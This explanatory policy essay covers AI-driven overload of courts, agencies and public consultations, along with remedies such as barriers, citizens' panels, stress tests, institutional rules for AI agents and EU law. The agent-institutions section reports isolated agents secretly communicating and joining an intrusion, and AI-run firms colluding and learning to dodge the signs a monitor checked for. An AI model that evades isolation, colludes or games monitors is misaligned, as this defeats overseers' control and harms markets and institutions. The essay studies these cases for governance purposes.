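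Outsiders could at least find out how developers make these choices. Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, propose examining who rates a model's answers, how the company settles disagreements among raters and which harms it puts first. One of their methods is to count phrases such as "return on investment" in company documents to see whether commercial or professional reasoning dominates. A company can easily choose its words to look good, so the paper's other methods, interviews and direct observation, are probably more reliable.

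Models that anyone can download and adapt also limit a developer's authority, because a government or a group of users can replace its principles with their own. But they also give the 480 tenants an easy way around the rule. Having more choice of models reduces both the power any developer holds over people and the effect of its restraint.

### Making access cost something again

Barriers are the quickest response. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had added a barrier in 14 of the 84 cases they studied. In Japan, for example, the authorities blocked certain internet addresses from submitting comments. Most barriers need little new equipment, but each one keeps out some people with good reasons to take part.

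| Barrier | What it reduces | Whom it is likely to shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | Submissions of every kind | People with little money |
| Identity check | False names and repeat submissions | People without documents, or afraid to give their names |
| Limit per person | Repeat submissions | People with several genuine grievances |
| Appointment in person | Submissions by software | Disabled people, and people who live far away or can't leave work |
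| Random selection | The number of participants | Almost everyone, including people with rare knowledge |
| Structured deliberation | Long written arguments | People whose point takes a page to explain |

As AI improves, the least harmful barriers may stop working first. Software can now solve many of the puzzles websites use to keep it out, and it can fill in a complicated form as easily as a simple one. More harmful barriers, such as fees and compulsory appointments, will keep working.

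Identity checks are fairer where nearly everyone has a digital identity. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend credentials that prove someone is a real person without revealing who they are. An agency could then limit each person to one letter while letting them stay anonymous. That would not limit the letter's length, and some in German social courts have run to more than 4,000 pages.

A barrier can also target businesses that profit from filing. Dutch municipalities faced a surge of objections to the property valuations used to set taxes. According to Schmitz and colleagues, a reform stopped intermediary organizations from collecting fees on certain requests. This removes a commercial reason to file in bulk and avoids charging property owners, although some owners may have needed the intermediaries' help.

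A randomly selected panel can replace an open invitation to participate. In 2024, Taiwan brought together 447 randomly chosen citizens in 44 online rooms to discuss advertisements that impersonated public figures. An AI system combined their proposals the same day. Parliament then passed a law that made platforms liable for such advertisements, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that the number of these advertisements fell by 94% within a year. The law presumably caused most of that fall, and politicians might have passed it anyway, but the case shows that a panel can produce usable proposals quickly.

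A panel would suit the stove consultation less well. If the agency chose 100 of the million stove owners at random, the heating engineer would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being among them. On a deliberation platform, participants vote on short statements, and the software highlights the ones that people with different views support. This is a good way to find out what the public will accept. A statement about a faulty test method might get few votes because few people could judge it, so the agency would still need a separate channel for technical evidence.

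### Deciding more cases with AI

The court would need two and a half times its current capacity to hear every tenant. In 21 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments introduced AI tools in response to the extra demand, nearly always for a single step of the work. Brazil uses such tools to detect fake medical certificates in disability benefit claims.

Some of the work could be eliminated without using AI. If a government's records already show that a person is entitled to a benefit, it can pay without waiting for an application. This shuts out only people whose records are missing or wrong. But larger reforms of this kind can take decades. The 13 redesigns in the data were all small, such as a South Korean service that checks whether case numbers are real.

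Faster processing also doesn't help if the budget assumes that many people won't apply. Suppose 100,000 people qualify for a £1,000 benefit but only 60,000 claim it, so the government budgets £60 million. If AI assistants help another 30,000 people claim, the government has to find £30 million more or cut each payment to about £667. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its budgets on past rates of claiming, according to Schmitz and colleagues.

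AI that helps to decide cases can make appeals less useful. Suppose that judges get 80 of 1,000 cases wrong and an independent appeal court corrects 60 of those mistakes, which leaves 20. An AI system that gets only 40 cases wrong halves the initial error rate. But if the appeal judges rely on the same system and correct only 10 of those mistakes, 30 wrong judgments remain, which is 10 more than without the AI.

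An appeal court also cannot assume that the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its decision. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend checking how the decision changes when the facts change. If a model writes that it ruled for the tenant because of the date on the landlord's photograph, a clerk can change the date and run the case again. If the result stays the same, the stated reason is doubtful. Nobody can rerun a human judge this way, so AI decisions could in some respects be easier to check, provided the court records the model's version and everything the model used.

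Responsibility is harder to preserve. An official who signs 200 AI-drafted decisions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each and little chance of catching a mistake, but is still formally responsible for all of them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want courts and agencies to agree in advance on Institutional Safety Levels, which link each use of AI to certain safeguards. A court that moved from AI-written internal memos to AI recommendations on bail would have to tell defendants, keep full records, have a person approve each decision and offer an appeal. The person approving decisions would be unlikely to catch mistakes unless the court also limited how many one person may sign in a day.

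### Testing institutions as well as models

An agency could test how many letters it can handle before a real flood arrives. The stove agency could take an old consultation in which it knows which ten letters mattered and mix in 1,000 machine-written ones, then 10,000, then 100,000. Each time, officials who had never seen the letters would get the same number of weeks to sort them. The results would show roughly how many letters staff can sort before they start to miss some of the ten.

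Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose simulating such tests, with language models playing the public. Simulations are much cheaper than tests that take officials away from their work, but the simulated public shares the biases of the models behind it. For example, if its letters are more alike than real people's, the agency's sorting software may look better than it is.

Researchers have run some tests on real institutions. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, submitted 1,001 machine-written comments to a federal consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, more than half of the total. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew them. People who later tried to tell such comments from human ones did no better than chance. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to American state legislators, some written by students and some by a language model. The legislators' response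 rate was less than two percentage points lower for the machine-written emails. Officials had trouble recognizing machine-written text in both experiments, but neither experiment increased the volume to the point where staff began to overlook things.

Written rules can also be stress-tested. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) describes a method for applying all of a university's published policies, as they stand, to increasingly capable AI systems to find the first level of ability at which the policies no longer provide a complete response. For instance, a rule about students using chatbots for essays might not cover an agent that takes a whole online course for a student. The method finds gaps in the documents, but staff may still handle a case sensibly when no rule covers it, or badly even when one does.

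Testers have to know what to measure, but people often discover a latent function only after losing it, so agencies also need to keep monitoring after people start using a new tool. Many agencies lack basic figures. Schmitz and colleagues had yearly volumes for only 25 of their 84 cases. Recording how many submissions arrive, how long they are and how much time staff spend on each would take little work. Checking the quality of decisions takes far more, and an overloaded agency would have to pull staff from work it is already behind on.

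### Rules for groups of AI agents

Where AI agents do most of the work, people can design the institution around them. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) argues that AI research should study the rules that govern groups of agents as well as the agents themselves. Törnberg draws seven principles from the social sciences and applies them to a journal in which AI agents write and review the papers.

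| Principle | Rule for the journal | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shared work | Operators earn the right to submit by reviewing | Agents write superficial reviews or trade favours |
| Accountable authority | Editors keep their role by performing well, and others can appeal | Established editors gather power |
| Separate functions | Reviewers judge whether a paper is sound, not whether it is important | The journal fills with sound but trivial papers |
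| Independent views | Reviewers come from different operators and model families | Different models still make the same mistakes |
| Criticism and correction | Agents earn rewards for replications and valid challenges | Pointless challenges take up time |
| Human direction | People set the goals, and agents choose the methods | Agents chase what is measurable and miss surprises |
| Learning | People compare different rules and revise them | Agents develop habits that get round the rules |

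The shared-work rule is the most promising for overload. If every paper needs three reviews and every operator has to supply three reviews before submitting a paper, reviewing capacity grows as fast as the number of papers. A fixed limit such as arXiv's caps each submitter's papers regardless of how many more people have time to check. Human journals could also adopt the shared-work rule, but hurried reviews would count unless somebody checked them.

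Törnberg has built such a journal, called MoltJournal, and proposes giving matched groups of agents different rules to see which rules work best. The paper reports no results from these experiments, but it describes how agents can develop practices that nobody planned. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI intended about 1,200 agents to work in isolation, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the intrusion.

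*Institutional AI* reports an experiment with enforced rules. Two AI-run firms repeatedly decided how much of each product to make, and could earn more by dividing the market between them. In some runs they had no rules, and in others their instructions forbade collusion. In a third group of runs, a program checked the publicly available figures for signs of this. It issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, and could suspend a firm.

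| Condition (90 runs each) | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 44.4% |
| Enforced rules | 5.6% |

The written ban made no reliable difference, but the enforced rules worked for all six combinations of models. They had to be applied constantly, with 427 fines across the 90 runs. The researchers measured collusion partly by the same signs that triggered the fines: how far each firm specialized and how concentrated each market became. The firms clearly learned to avoid those signs. Their total profits fell by about 16%, which suggests more competition, but the fines account for some of that drop. The written ban was an instruction to existing models, so its failure does not show that training a model to avoid collusion would fail.

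Other researchers apply institutional design at different scales. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) applies it inside a single AI system, whose parts would compete for computing resources under rules that put bad behaviour at a disadvantage. People would choose the parts, set the rules and monitor the results. Chai does not expect this to prevent all misalignment, but does expect it to put misaligned parts at a disadvantage and let people detect and correct the misalignment. This could make a model more reliable, but a reliable model would still write another letter after a million had already been written.

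*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes aligning AI and institutions together. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) summarizes the idea as asking regulators to look at the AI system, the organization that uses it and the society around them. A well-behaved model can still do harm if a company builds an exploitative business on it. Regulators would still need to decide which institutional failures to look for.

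### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates "systemic risk", but it ties the term to individual models. A systemic risk is one that comes from the most capable general-purpose models and could spread widely and seriously affect the European market, public health, safety, rights or society as a whole. Developers have to evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the law's timetable, the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026.

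Overloaded courts could count as harm to society as a whole. But many developers follow an official code of practice that names four risks they must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They are also supposed to look for other risks, yet a developer could easily leave out a slow decline in the quality of court judgments.

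The Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" uses, which include helping judges to interpret evidence and law. Those systems must keep records and allow human oversight. An assistant that helps a tenant write a claim does not fall into this category, so the Act is stricter about the tools courts use than about the tools people use to write claims. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the amendment mainly delayed the rules and left in place demands that were excessive from the start. Courts can adopt high-risk systems before the rules apply.

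The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to the problem because it requires the largest online services to assess their effects on public debate and elections. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT under these rules as a very large search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that its search function is now subject to risk assessments, independent audits and data access requirements. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* that OpenAI had until the end of November to comply. It is less clear whether these duties apply when a user asks ChatGPT to draft a complaint without using search.

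California's 2025 law on advanced AI is narrower still. It deals with catastrophic risks, meaning those in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. None of these laws requires anyone to measure the combined load that several companies' assistants place on a court or agency.

### Matching the response to the failure

| Failure | Response that fits best | Main weakness |
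|---|---|---|
| Overload | More capacity, with temporary barriers during a surge | AI-assisted decisions can be harder to appeal |
| Lost signals | New ways to show quality, such as trial jobs or deposits | Newcomers may lack the money |
| Correlated errors | Independent checkers and a variety of models | Models from different companies still share some errors |
| Lost human leverage | Legal rights, and posts that only people may hold | A government can repeal the rights and abolish the posts |

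Training assistants helps most with overload when the extra material is padding or hopeless claims, and does little when it consists of many short, sound claims.

A fee can't always restore a lost signal. In the earlier example of job applications, employers paid 100 to workers who sent a tailored application and 60 to everyone else, until AI cut the cost of writing one to 1. Everyone would still apply if the fee were 30, since they would keep 69, but nobody would if it were 45, since they would keep only 54. A deposit works better because able workers are more likely to get it back. Suppose workers put down 60 and lose it if the job goes badly, which happens to 5% of able workers and 70% of the others. An able worker who applies can expect to keep 96, but any other worker only 57, which is less than the 60 they would get without applying. A neutral person has to decide which jobs went badly,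 because employers would be tempted to keep the deposits.

Journals and courts need to coordinate to reduce correlated errors, because if each buys the most accurate model, they may all end up with the same one. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want public bodies to buy from several companies and compare the models' answers. Even rival models share many errors, so it also makes sense for some people to reach their own view before they see any AI report.

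Lost leverage is the hardest to repair, and using AI to relieve overload can reduce leverage further by replacing officials who could refuse an unlawful order. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest limiting how far AI may act alone in government, and setting up citizens' assemblies whose advice regulators must either follow or publicly reject with reasons. An assembly gives people a voice, but not the power to withhold something the government needs. A country could preserve some of that power by requiring judges, police officers and tax officials to be human, even where software would do the job better. Someone would then have to defend the extra expense in every budget.
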